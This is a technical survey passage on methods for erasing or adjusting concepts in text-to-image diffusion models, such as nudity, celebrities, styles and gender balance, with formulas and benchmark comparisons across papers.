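| Concept ablation | 12.4% | 32.8% | 47.2% | 53% | 8.1 | 35.2 |
| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 45.2% | 48.4% | 42% | 3.8 | – |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 36.7% | 42.5% | 42% | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| GEM | 6.8% | 19.6% | 28.8% | 10% | 8.2 | 3.5 |

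ESD, which had removed most nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, barely worked here, so replacing noise with velocity in the formula is not enough. But concept ablation, also from 2023, beat EraseAnything on three of the four sets, which weakens the case that only methods designed for the new architecture can work on it. GEM removed the most nudity and changed ordinary images about as much as EraseFlow and concept ablation did. It still left explicit content in about a fifth of the images from T2I-RiskyPrompts, and its developers did not test it against attacks aimed at the edited model.

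People and characters were easier to erase. After GEM erased Albert Einstein, an image-reading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised him in 1 of 100 images and still recognised three other public figures in 83% of theirs, compared with 77% after UCE and 58% after EraseFlow. When the cartoon character Son Goku was erased, however, UCE preserved three other characters in 95% of images and GEM in 77%. GEM preserved Naruto, who is also from Japanese animation, in only 34%. UCE's closed-form edit thus remains useful on FLUX for a sharply defined character, even though it fails on nudity. In the GEM paper, the only erasure tested on Stable Diffusion 3 was of the character Stitch. He remained in 2 of 100 images, and the other characters were preserved in 90% of theirs.

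*FlowErase-RL* reports a second comparison, on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of the model. After EraseAnything, the erased objects still appeared in 79% of images and the objects it should have kept appeared in 72%, so it was hardly selective. For ESD, both figures were about 55%. FlowErase-RL reduced the erased objects to 0.8% and kept the others at 98.1%. It generates several images for each prompt and rewards those that best match a version of the prompt without the concept, rather than training toward a fixed target prediction. For nudity, it also uses a detector's score. Some training batches instead reward good images of unrelated subjects, and the share of these batches rises when erasure is going well.

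### Models that draw in a few steps

FLUX.1 Schnell is one of a growing number of distilled models, which developers train to imitate a slower model but generate images in fewer steps, typically two to eight instead of 50 or more. Erasing a concept from the slower model and distilling it again takes a lot of compute, and the erasure may not carry over. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore edit the distilled model directly in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

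They build on preference-based methods, such as DUO and SafetyDPO, which learn from pairs of images. The program generates an unsafe image, adds noise until only its rough layout remains, and denoises it again with a safe prompt. The result is a similar picture without the target concept. With $z^+$ for the safe image and $z^-$ for the unsafe one, the standard loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(z^+) - \Delta(z^-)]\big)\right]$$

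$$\Delta(z) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the edited model becomes better than the original at denoising the safe image and worse at denoising the unsafe one, both under the unsafe prompt. Chatthee and colleagues object that worse denoising can produce an ugly picture of the target instead of a picture of something else.

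In an ordinary diffusion model, a given error in the predicted noise means a proportional error in the finished image. Patel and colleagues show that this need not hold in distilled models, because some of them calculate the finished image differently. Their method, CePU, uses the model's direct estimate of the finished image, $f_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and replaces $\Delta$ with

$$\Delta^{C}(z) = \lVert f_\theta(z_t,t,c) - f_\theta(z_{t'},t',c)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert f_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - f_{\theta^*}(z_{t'},t',c)\rVert_2^2$$

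where $t'$ is a slightly less noisy step than $t$. A few-step model should arrive at the same finished image from either step. CePU strengthens this agreement for safe images and breaks it for unsafe ones, while a separate term keeps predictions for safe prompts close to the original. The derivation drops the terms that link distant time steps, so Patel and colleagues describe the new measure as a heuristic.

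CePU's main benefit was that it did less damage to other concepts. On DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a four-step model based on Stable Diffusion, the standard preference loss, SafetyDPO and CePU all removed Angelina Jolie completely. A detector recognised other celebrities in 68% of the unedited model's images, compared with 9% after training with the standard loss, 33% with SafetyDPO and 55% with CePU. On the older DreamShaper-V7-LCM, CePU still left Jolie recognisable in 19% of images, down from 80%.

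The older preference methods suppressed nudity better than one would expect from the argument about mismatched errors. Across six sets of prompts, NudeNet made 3,120 detections in images from the unedited DreamShaper-V8-LCM, 260 after training with the standard loss and 130 after CePU. On SD-Turbo, CePU reduced detections from 876 to 6, while SafetyDPO reduced them to 16 and changed harmless images more. SD-Turbo's developers distilled it without training it to give the same finished image from every step, so CePU's success there must have some further explanation. The edit takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, while distilling a model again can take 32 hours or more of computing time on a faster one.

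## Switching off neurons and learned features during generation

A developer can change the model's internal activity during generation, as CARE does with value vectors, instead of editing the weights. Choosing which activity to change is difficult because a neuron (one entry in a layer's output) can respond to several unrelated things, so silencing it may remove more than the target concept.

Several recent methods train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activity. The autoencoder converts each activity vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Some features match recognisable concepts, such as cats or a cartoon style, and the developer can suppress those features and leave the rest alone.

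### How SAeUron suppresses a concept

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a copy from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for concept erasure, that had been fine-tuned to draw 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles.

They first looked for the best place to intervene by bypassing each cross-attention block in turn. Bypassing one block in the enlarging half of the U-Net almost eliminated the style, while bypassing the block before it did the most damage to objects. They trained an autoencoder for each of these two blocks.

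To collect training data, they generated images from 81,600 short prompts and recorded each block's output at all 50 denoising steps. The output is a 16 by 16 grid of positions with 1,280 numbers at each, and every position counts as a separate training example. For one such vector $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

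The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ expands the 1,280 numbers into 20,480 features, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then rebuilds the vector as a sum in which each active feature contributes its own fixed direction. The offset $b$ is also learned. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the reconstruction error using only features that have been inactive for a long time. This term keeps features from falling permanently out of use. During training, the limit of 32 is an average over a batch, so detailed parts of an image can use more features than plain backgrounds.

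Nothing in this training names a concept, so the next step is to find which features belong to the target $c$. Let $\mu_i(t,D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at step $t$ over a set of examples $D$. With $D_c$ for examples that contain the concept and $D_{\neg c}$ for the others, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}_i(t,c) = \frac{\mu_i(t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,D_c)+\delta} - \frac{\mu_i(t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,D_{\neg c})+\delta}$$

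where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that supplies 2% of all feature activity in pictures of flowers and 0.3% in other pictures scores 0.017 for flowers. Dividing by the totals stops features that are active everywhere from dominating the ranking. Only features above a very high percentile qualify, which usually means one for a style and about two for an object.

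During generation, the program encodes the block's output at each step and changes the selected features:

$$f_i' = \begin{cases}\gamma_c\,\mu_i(t,D_c)\,f_i & \text{if } f_i > \mu_i(t,D)\\ f_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $D$ contains all the examples and $\gamma_c$ is a negative number. The method decodes the changed features and adds back the part of $h$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the next block receives

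$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(f'-f)$$

The negative multiplier makes the feature's activation negative instead of just setting it to zero. If a feature has an activation of 3 and an average of 2 on the target concept, $\gamma_c=-1$ changes the activation to $-6$. This moves $h$ by 9 units along the feature's direction, while setting the activation to zero would move it by 3. Cywiński and Deja used $-1$ for every style and tuned the value separately for each object, going as low as $-30$ for cats, frogs and fish. At $-30$, $h$ would move by 183 units in the same example.

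They also checked that the selected features matched their concepts. Butterfly features were active on the butterfly and not on its background, whatever the style. When they strengthened a style's features during generation from an empty prompt, the images took on that style. This result is better evidence of control than a heatmap alone.

### Benchmark results

UnlearnCanvas uses prompts such as "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style". After each edit, one classifier labels the object in each generated image and another labels the style. In the table, "erased" is the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognises the target, and "kept" is the share in which it still recognises a concept the edit was meant to preserve.

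| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

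SAeUron had the best average for styles and came second to SalUn for objects. But erasing an object with SAeUron often spoiled the style of the remaining picture.

The autoencoders had an advantage because their training prompts named every object and style in the benchmark. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half the styles, it erased 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the styles it had not seen. When it erased an unseen style, other styles remained recognisable in only 67.4% of images.

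The object scores also vary between papers. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) ran the public version of SAeUron and found that it erased 87.2% of objects and kept 74.1% of styles. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) report 78.8% and 95.6% for the same method. A stronger edit removes more of the target but does more damage, so differences in tuning may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a lead of a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

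The classifiers also can't distinguish a clean removal from a ruined picture. This affected a test with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a few extra tokens to bring an erased concept back. In the SAEmnesia paper's version of the test, the attack reduced SAeUron's object erasure from 83.7% to 34.2%. Cywiński and Deja argue that many of the attack's apparent successes are images with no clear object that the classifier labelled as the erased object by chance. The similarity between the images and the object's name barely rose, from 0.233 to 0.240. But if a classifier labels such images by chance, some of the original 83.7% may also have been unrecognisable pictures rather than good ones.

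The results for nudity are much stronger. Cassano and colleagues report that NudeNet found 18 exposed body parts across the I2P images with SAeUron applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model had 743 in the same kind of test.

### When several concepts share a feature

An autoencoder learns to rebuild activity from as few features as possible, so it tends to reuse them. If cartoon dogs and cartoon flowers both have bold outlines, it may represent those outlines with one feature instead of two. Suppressing that feature to remove cartoon dogs then also changes cartoon flowers. Kim and colleagues found this kind of damage when they used SAeUron to erase "Dogs in Cartoon style".

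The opposite problem, known as feature splitting, occurs when one concept is spread over several features, so that suppressing one leaves part of the concept in place. SAEmnesia addresses splitting by assigning each concept a single feature. Cassano and colleagues start from a trained autoencoder and continue training it with labels taken from the prompts. For each concept present, they add the loss

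$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v_c)$$

where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's value before TopK and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the feature responds more strongly to its concept. Another term discourages object features from being active together with style features.

After this training, the best feature for flowers scored 0.040, up from 0.017. The developer no longer has to search for the right number of features, so there are 7 settings to test for each concept instead of 210. SAEmnesia erased 94.7% of objects while keeping 91.4% of other objects and 88.5% of styles. When set to remove nine objects together, it erased 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But the model then drew only 60.9% of the retained concepts recognisably, so interference still built up. The training separates objects from styles but not one object from another, and Cassano and colleagues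 acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere.

Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different patterns of activity. For each training example, it averages the features over the image, giving more weight to positions that pay more attention to the concept's words. It scales the result to length 1 to give a vector $u_i$, then adds a contrastive loss:

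$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $P(i)$ contains the other examples of the same concept as example $i$, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The loss is small when an example resembles others of its own concept much more than it resembles anything else.

Suppose a cartoon dog's pattern has a similarity of 0.9 to another cartoon dog and 0.8 to a cartoon flower. If these are the only comparisons, the loss is 0.21. If training reduces the similarity to the flower to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.003. To erase combinations of object and style, SAEParate gives four times the weight to examples that share only the object or only the style. The flower shares only the style, so the initial loss rises from 0.21 to 0.67, and training separates the dog and flower patterns more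 strongly.

The encoder also has an extra nonlinear layer, because a single matrix has limited ability to separate overlapping patterns. In a smaller training run, the ordinary autoencoder erased 58.1% of objects. Adding only the contrastive loss raised this to 83.8%, adding only the extra layer lowered it to 47.6%, and adding both raised it to 95.6%.

SAEParate's advantage is clearest when the target is a combination. Here "same style" and "same object" refer to retained combinations that share one half of the target, such as cartoon flowers or dogs in another style:

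| Method | Target combination erased | Same style kept | Same object kept | Unrelated combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The comparison puts SAEmnesia at a disadvantage because its developers did not design it for combinations. SAEParate also trains with labels for the combinations it will later remove, and at least a fifth of each training batch comes from those combinations. The result therefore applies mainly to targets the developer knows in advance. Training this autoencoder took about 69 hours on one NVIDIA B200, a data-centre graphics card. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a diffusion transformer, SAEParate again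 did better than SAeUron.

### Detecting a concept without steering its feature

A feature that identifies a concept accurately can still be a poor way to control it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured how negative multipliers change the model's activity. With typical multipliers for SAeUron and SAEmnesia, about 28% of the values fell outside the range that the unedited model produces. Activity vectors normally have a length of around 100, but some edited vectors reached 1,000. Later layers never receive such inputs in the unedited model.

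An image-reading model found visible defects, such as grey patches, in 57% of SAeUron's edited images and 50% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% of unedited images. The model probably missed many defects, because on a smaller set of SAEmnesia's images it found them in 40%, while 18 people found them in 91%.

Cassano and colleagues propose using the autoencoder only to locate the concept. Wherever a selected feature is active, their method, PER, replaces the activity with activity copied from a random position where the concept is absent. It also replaces the activity at immediately neighbouring positions, because an object's influence extends past its outline. When combined with SAeUron's features, PER erased 85% of objects if it included these neighbours, but only 49% if it didn't.

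This lowered the defect rate from 57% to 16% for SAeUron and from 50% to 16% for SAEmnesia. Erasure fell by two or three points, while the share of styles kept rose from 74% to 87% for SAeUron and from 88% to 98% for SAEmnesia. Some objects hardly benefited. With SAeUron's features, the defect rate fell only from 57% to 53% when dogs were removed and did not improve when humans were removed. The model itself produced each copied vector, but a patch of background in the middle of a face may still be an unusual combination.

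PER also can't make up for a poor choice of features. On SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, steering erased only 13.9% of objects and left defects in 61% of images. PER reduced defects to 8% of images but still erased only 14.4% of objects.

### Silencing neurons without an autoencoder

A simpler approach is to switch off some of the model's own neurons. In the 2024 LocoGen paper, Basu and colleagues tried this on the key and value matrices of the two layers they had linked to artistic style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They passed the text vectors for an artist's name through each matrix and compared the outputs with those for prompts without a particular style. For each of the 1,280 outputs, they calculated a z-score, which measures the difference between the two groups relative to normal variation. During generation, they set the outputs with the largest differences to zero.

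Dropping 50 outputs weakened the style, and dropping 100 weakened it further but made the images worse. Basu and colleagues think the dropped neurons also carry other visual attributes. Autoencoder features have the same problem. The z-score selects neurons whose output changes with the artist's name, but it doesn't measure how much each one affects the picture.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, instead learn which neurons to silence by looking at the finished image. They worked on FLUX.1 Schnell. Let $F_\theta(\epsilon,c)$ be the result of the whole generation process from noise $\epsilon$ and prompt $c$. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights, $C_R$ for prompts that name the target and $C_N$ for neutral prompts, the loss is

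$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c\in C_R}\lVert F_\theta(\epsilon,c)-F_{\theta^*}(\epsilon,\varnothing)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\in C_N}\lVert F_\theta(\epsilon,c)-F_{\theta^*}(\epsilon,c)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term makes a target prompt produce what the original model would draw with no prompt, and the second preserves neutral images. ESD constrains the prediction at each step, whereas this loss leaves the intermediate steps free as long as the final result is right. The program can change only a mask over the neurons:

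$$\theta = M\odot\theta^*, \qquad M\in\{0,1\}^{|\theta^*|}$$

All of a neuron's weights share one mask value. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so training uses values in between and rounds them at the end. The gradient must also pass back through every generation step. To save memory, the program stores only the result of each step and recomputes the rest when needed.

The table shows how often LLaVA, an image-reading model, still detected the target in images from ordinary prompts:

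| Target | Unedited model | ESD | Concept ablation | Neuron masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, knives and drugs | 100% | 78% | 90% | 43% |
| Copyrighted characters | 100% | 81% | 11% | 10% |
| Artistic styles | 37% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Nudity | 64% | 22% | 42% | 4% |

Masking removed the most in every category and did little harm to general quality. For nudity, FID rose only from 40.4 to 41.3. Small objects such as weapons were the hardest to remove. The low score for styles is less impressive because FLUX.1 Schnell rarely reproduced them even without masking.

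The choice of layers made a large difference. Masking only attention layers left nudity in 34% of images, and masking only feed-forward layers left it in 58%. Masking feed-forward and normalisation layers together gave the 4% result. The result also depended on the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 20 and kept only those that gave consistent backgrounds, so that the mask would respond to the target instead of to changes in scenery. Without this filtering, 28% of images contained nudity.

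### Run-time changes and lasting edits

Some changes to activity can become ordinary weight edits. If a layer computes $Wh$ and the edit multiplies the result by a fixed matrix $A$, then

$$A(Wh) = (AW)h$$

and the developer can store $AW$ in place of $W$. Silencing the second of two neurons, for example, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

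Basu and colleagues' dropout has this form, so a developer could make it permanent by setting the chosen rows of the key and value matrices to zero. The masks for FLUX.1 Schnell are also fixed after training and can become part of the model file.

No single matrix can reproduce SAeUron's intervention, because TopK selects different features at each image position, the multiplier applies only above a threshold, and the averages change from step to step. A developer could fine-tune the model to imitate the suppressed version, but that would be a new edit with its own errors.

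The same limit applies to any method that first checks what the image contains. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds modules to a frozen Stable Diffusion 2.1. These modules locate unsafe regions and replace the attention output only there. On I2P, NudeNet detections fell from 586 to 55. Applying the same change to the whole image lowered detections further, to 48, but raised FID from 12.1 to 20.7. Ordinary weights can't store the ability to leave safe regions alone, because it depends on a mask calculated for each image.

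Run-time methods are convenient for a company that hosts its own model, because it can turn an edit on for some users and off for others, adjust its strength without retraining, and inspect which parts of an image triggered it. Cywiński and Deja estimate that their autoencoder slows generation by 10%, while Kim and colleagues measured only 2%, from 2.93 to 2.98 seconds per image. Each autoencoder adds about 200 megabytes. Preparation takes more time, since the original two autoencoders took 28 and 59 hours to train on one graphics card, and each object needs its own settings.

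Imperfect reconstruction is harder to avoid. SAeUron's two autoencoders leave 18% and 20% of the variance in the activity unexplained. Adding this remainder back preserves other content, but also any trace of the target it contains. Cassano and colleagues (2026) describe the step as passing on the reconstruction alone, which would remove those traces along with useful detail.

Users of an open-weight model can leave out the autoencoder, as they can with CARE. In the SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues consider it an advantage that detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. Merging a mask into the weights at least keeps the deleted values out of the edited file.

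## Edits that give finer control over what is drawn

Most of the edits described so far remove something. The same techniques can also change how often an attribute appears, how strong it is, or which users see it. Erasure aims to leave none of the target, but someone has to choose the ratio or strength for these other edits because there is no obvious correct value.

### Balancing the people in images of a profession

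When the prompt names a CEO, only 6% of Stable Diffusion's images show women. Gandikota and colleagues correct such ratios with UCE. Instead of replacing the profession's output, as in an erasure, the edit shifts it along the directions of the attributes:

$$v_i^* = W_{\text{old}}\,(c_i + \beta_1 a_1 + \dots + \beta_p a_p)$$

Here $c_i$ is the text vector for the profession, and $a_1$ to $a_p$ are the vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female". Nobody knows the right shifts $\beta_m$ in advance, so the procedure finds them by trial:

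1. Generate sample images for each profession and let CLIP classify them, which gives the current share $r_m$ of each attribute.
2. If every share is within 5 percentage points of its goal $g_m$, move the profession from the edit list to the preserve list.
3. Otherwise, set $\beta_m = \eta\,(g_m - r_m)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and calculate the shifted keys and values.
4. Apply the UCE formula to all the professions still on the edit list, then return to step 1 with the new matrices.

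If the goal is for half of CEOs to be women, the first round shifts the output by $0.44\eta$ towards "female" and by the same amount away from "male". If the share of women then rises to 30%, the next shift is only $0.20\eta$. Freezing a finished profession in step 2 matters because editing one profession can change others. For example, an edit that produces more female doctors may also produce more female teachers.

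Gandikota and colleagues tested the result on 35 professions from WinoBias, a collection of gender-stereotyped occupations, with 250 images for each. They measured the distance from an even gender split as a fraction of the 50% target, so 0 means an even split and 1 means every image shows the same gender. The average fell from 0.67 to 0.22, roughly a change from an 84:16 split to 61:39. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preserve list.

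The average hides large differences between professions. Converted into the share of the more common gender, some of the results are:

| Profession | Before | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 91% | 52% |
| Carpenter | 96% | 53% |
| Doctor | 89% | 60% |
| Nurse | 99% | 70% |
| Developer | 95% | 76% |
| Writer | 58% | 66% |
| Counsellor | 53% | 70% |

Writers, counsellors and clerks started fairly balanced and became less so. Only 10 of the 36 professions in the full table ended within 5 points of an even split, although the procedure is supposed to continue until all of them do. Later edits may have disturbed professions that were already frozen, because the formula preserves them only approximately. The samples in step 1 may also have been too small to give accurate ratios.

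For race, Gandikota and colleagues show sample images but no numerical results, because they consider automatic classification of race too unreliable. This unreliability is also a problem for the method, which needs a classifier to decide when to stop. Because attributes interact, an edit that adds Native Americans to images of a profession could also increase the share of men. In the unedited model, 96% of images of "a native american person" showed men, compared with 48% for "a black person".

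Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, identify a different drawback. They found that UCE and several other methods made the gender mix more even but also produced many more images that a classifier could not recognise as the occupation. They attribute this to editing the text encoder or the denoising network alone, because each has adapted to the other. Their method first trains the text encoder until "nurse" is equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse", then adjusts the denoising network to match. Across four occupations on Stable Diffusion, they report 30% better fairness than earlier methods and 88% fewer incoherent images.

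Newer models still need such corrections. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found severe gender bias in FLUX's images of carpenters and judges. Its method and the older ones it tested all made the images more diverse.

### Who chooses the goal ratios

In UCE, the editor sets the target proportions. Gandikota and colleagues chose a 50:50 split between men and women, and acknowledge that these two categories leave out non-binary people. *EquiSteer* (2026), which steers the model during generation, also aims for equal shares, but sensibly requires that a prompt for "a male doctor" give the same result as before. Neither procedure requires an equal target, so an editor could use the UCE loop to make 90% of generated doctors male.

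Nizam and Davis (2026) argue in *Who Defines Fairness?* that no single ratio is fair in every context. Their system lets the user choose equal shares, real-world statistics or a custom mix. For "doctor", a language model supplied figures of 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, whereas equal shares would give each group 25%. Using the statistics carries existing inequality in the profession into the images, while using equal shares misrepresents the profession's actual makeup. The system records the chosen goal and measures how far the images depart from it, so other people can check and dispute the choice, but it does not stop anyone from choosing a biased goal.

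Nizam and Davis rewrite the prompts and leave the model unchanged, so each user can choose a different ratio. A weight edit fixes one ratio for everyone who uses the edited file, which makes it more important to publish the goal.

For some prompts, it isn't clear what a balanced result would be. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that finds imbalances without being told what to look for. For "a peaceful moment", it reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 to 16 out of 32, an even split. But there is no particular reason why half of the images should include people.

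### Concept Sliders

Some attributes, such as age or the amount of snow, vary by degree. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA for each attribute and let the user set its strength. Let $c$ be the concept to adjust, such as "person", and let $c_+$ and $c_-$ be opposite descriptions, such as "old person" and "young person". The loss is the same as ESD's, but the frozen model's predictions combine into a different target:

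$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_+) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c_-)\big]$$

After training, each edited matrix becomes

$$W' = W + \alpha\,UD$$

where $UD$ is the LoRA's addition and $\alpha$ is the strength. Suppose one entry of the frozen model's prediction is 0.3 for "person", 0.5 for "old person" and 0.2 for "young person". With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.6. If the network responded in exact proportion to $\alpha$, a strength of 2 would give 0.9 and a strength of $-1$ would give 0, so the same LoRA could make a person look either older or younger.

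A direction found this way can include unrelated attributes. If the model associates old age with men, the age slider will also turn women into men. Training therefore repeats the comparison for a list of attributes to preserve, for example comparing "old Asian person" with "young Asian person", and adds up the differences. Race is the same on both sides of each comparison, so it should largely cancel out.

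Gandikota and colleagues measured interference as the share of 2,500 images in which changing the person's age also changed their apparent race or gender. Most of their tests used Stable Diffusion XL. In the table, a higher CLIP gain means a stronger change in age, and a lower LPIPS means the rest of the picture changed less.

| Method | Race or gender changed | CLIP gain | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
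| Concept Slider | 10% | 3.93 | 0.06 |
| Slider without attributes to preserve | 36% | 3.39 | 0.17 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 19% | 3.18 | 0.23 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 33% | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Guidance from a second prompt | 38% | 3.14 | 0.13 |

Prompt-to-Prompt changes a word in the prompt while reusing the original image's attention maps. The list of attributes to preserve made the largest difference, but someone has to write it. The test covers only race and gender, so an age slider could still change clothing or apparent wealth without affecting the scores.

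Pairs of images can replace the prompts when an attribute is hard to describe. The LoRA then learns to denoise the "before" image at negative strength and the "after" image at positive strength. A slider trained this way increased the average area of people's eyes by a factor of 2.75.

Sliders can also correct faults. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 Stable Diffusion XL images, but in only 22% with a slider for realistic hands. A general "repair" slider made images look more realistic in about 80% of 250 pairs. However, FID improved when the slider was moved towards more distortion, so a developer who relied on FID would have chosen the wrong setting.

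In *FreeSliders*, Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) retested Concept Sliders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found the strength setting hard to use. Equal steps in the strength $\alpha$ did not produce equal changes in the image, so a person could jump from young to old with little in between. The useful range also varied between concepts, and the original tests, which covered strengths from $-3$ to 3, could miss much of it. A calibration procedure that finds the range and respaces the steps raised their overall score for Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11, but it took 31 minutes per concept, while training the slider took 22.

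Their own version has no LoRA. At each step, it runs the frozen model with all three prompts and combines the predictions directly, which increases the time per image from 6.5 to 9.5 seconds. This version scored 3.56 with calibration and changed unrelated content less. The trained LoRA therefore mainly saves time during generation, because the unedited model can already provide the direction.

*Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts* (Sridhar and Vasconcelos, 2024) uses a learned text vector as the slider, which needs only 3 kilobytes of storage, compared with at least 8,922 for a LoRA. But Ezra and colleagues measured a range of only 0.08 for Prompt Sliders, compared with 2.54 for Concept Sliders, so Prompt Sliders barely changed the attribute in their tests.

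The approach also works with rectified flow. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small LoRA on the model's velocity using a few pairs of pictures with the lights on and off. The sign of the LoRA's strength then determines whether the lights in a scene are turned on or off.

### Better writing inside images

Sliders usually change many layers, but in the models that Staniszewski and colleagues searched, the words written in an image depend on only one to three layers. Stable Diffusion XL renders text poorly, so they trained a LoRA on the three layers that control its text, using 74,285 images that contained text. For comparison, they trained another LoRA on all the cross-attention layers. This one improved the text faster at first, but after about 20 epochs (passes through the training images) it began to overfit, and the model's images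 became much less varied. The three-layer LoRA continued to improve the text and hardly changed the variety of the images.

Training the three layers on 20,000 images gave better writing than training all the layers on 200,000. LoRAs on other groups of three layers performed much worse, and some made the writing worse than in the original model. This is good evidence that the search had found the right layers.

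Training improved the match between the written word and the requested one more for simple prompts than for elaborate ones. When the program replaced one word with another on a simple sign, the match rose from 0.34 to 0.43. For more elaborate scenes, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.33.

The same layers can also be used to keep offensive words out of a picture. A language model finds the offensive word in the prompt and suggests a harmless one, and only the selected layers receive the new prompt. In a test with 400 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, the average toxicity of the written text was 0.018, compared with 0.571 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Giving the new prompt to every layer worked about as well (0.015) but changed the picture more. For example, a man holding an angry sign looked calmer when every layer received the new prompt, whereas the targeted change left his expression mostly intact.

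### Safety settings that differ between users

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) train one model to apply different limits to different users. For example, parents may want to keep violent images from a child, while a medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that an ordinary filter would block.

Their method, PSA, represents each user as a vector and adds a second cross-attention operation to every block:

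$$Z' = A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{user}}$$

$A_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary output for the prompt. $A_{\text{user}}$ uses the same image queries but computes its keys and values from the user's vector with new matrices, the only part that PSA trains. Adding a new user requires 16 kilobytes of storage and no further training.

The training data consists of 44,100 pairs of safe and unsafe images, linked to 1,000 simulated users. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, used attributes such as age, religion and mental health to infer what each user would accept. For a violent pair, the training favours the safe image if the user bans violence, and the violent image if the user allows it and the prompt asks for it. What is allowed varies between users in seven categories, including hate, sexuality and self-harm. Lei and colleagues treat three others (illegal content, infringement of intellectual property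 and political content) as needing a single rule for everyone.

They tested five profiles, from the most permissive (L1) to the strictest (L5). The table shows how often two automatic detectors flagged images from their own set of prompts:

| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| SafetyDPO | 43.0% | 46.5% |
| PSA, L1 | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| PSA, L3 | 21.5% | 29.1% |
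| PSA, L5 | 20.3% | 9.6% |

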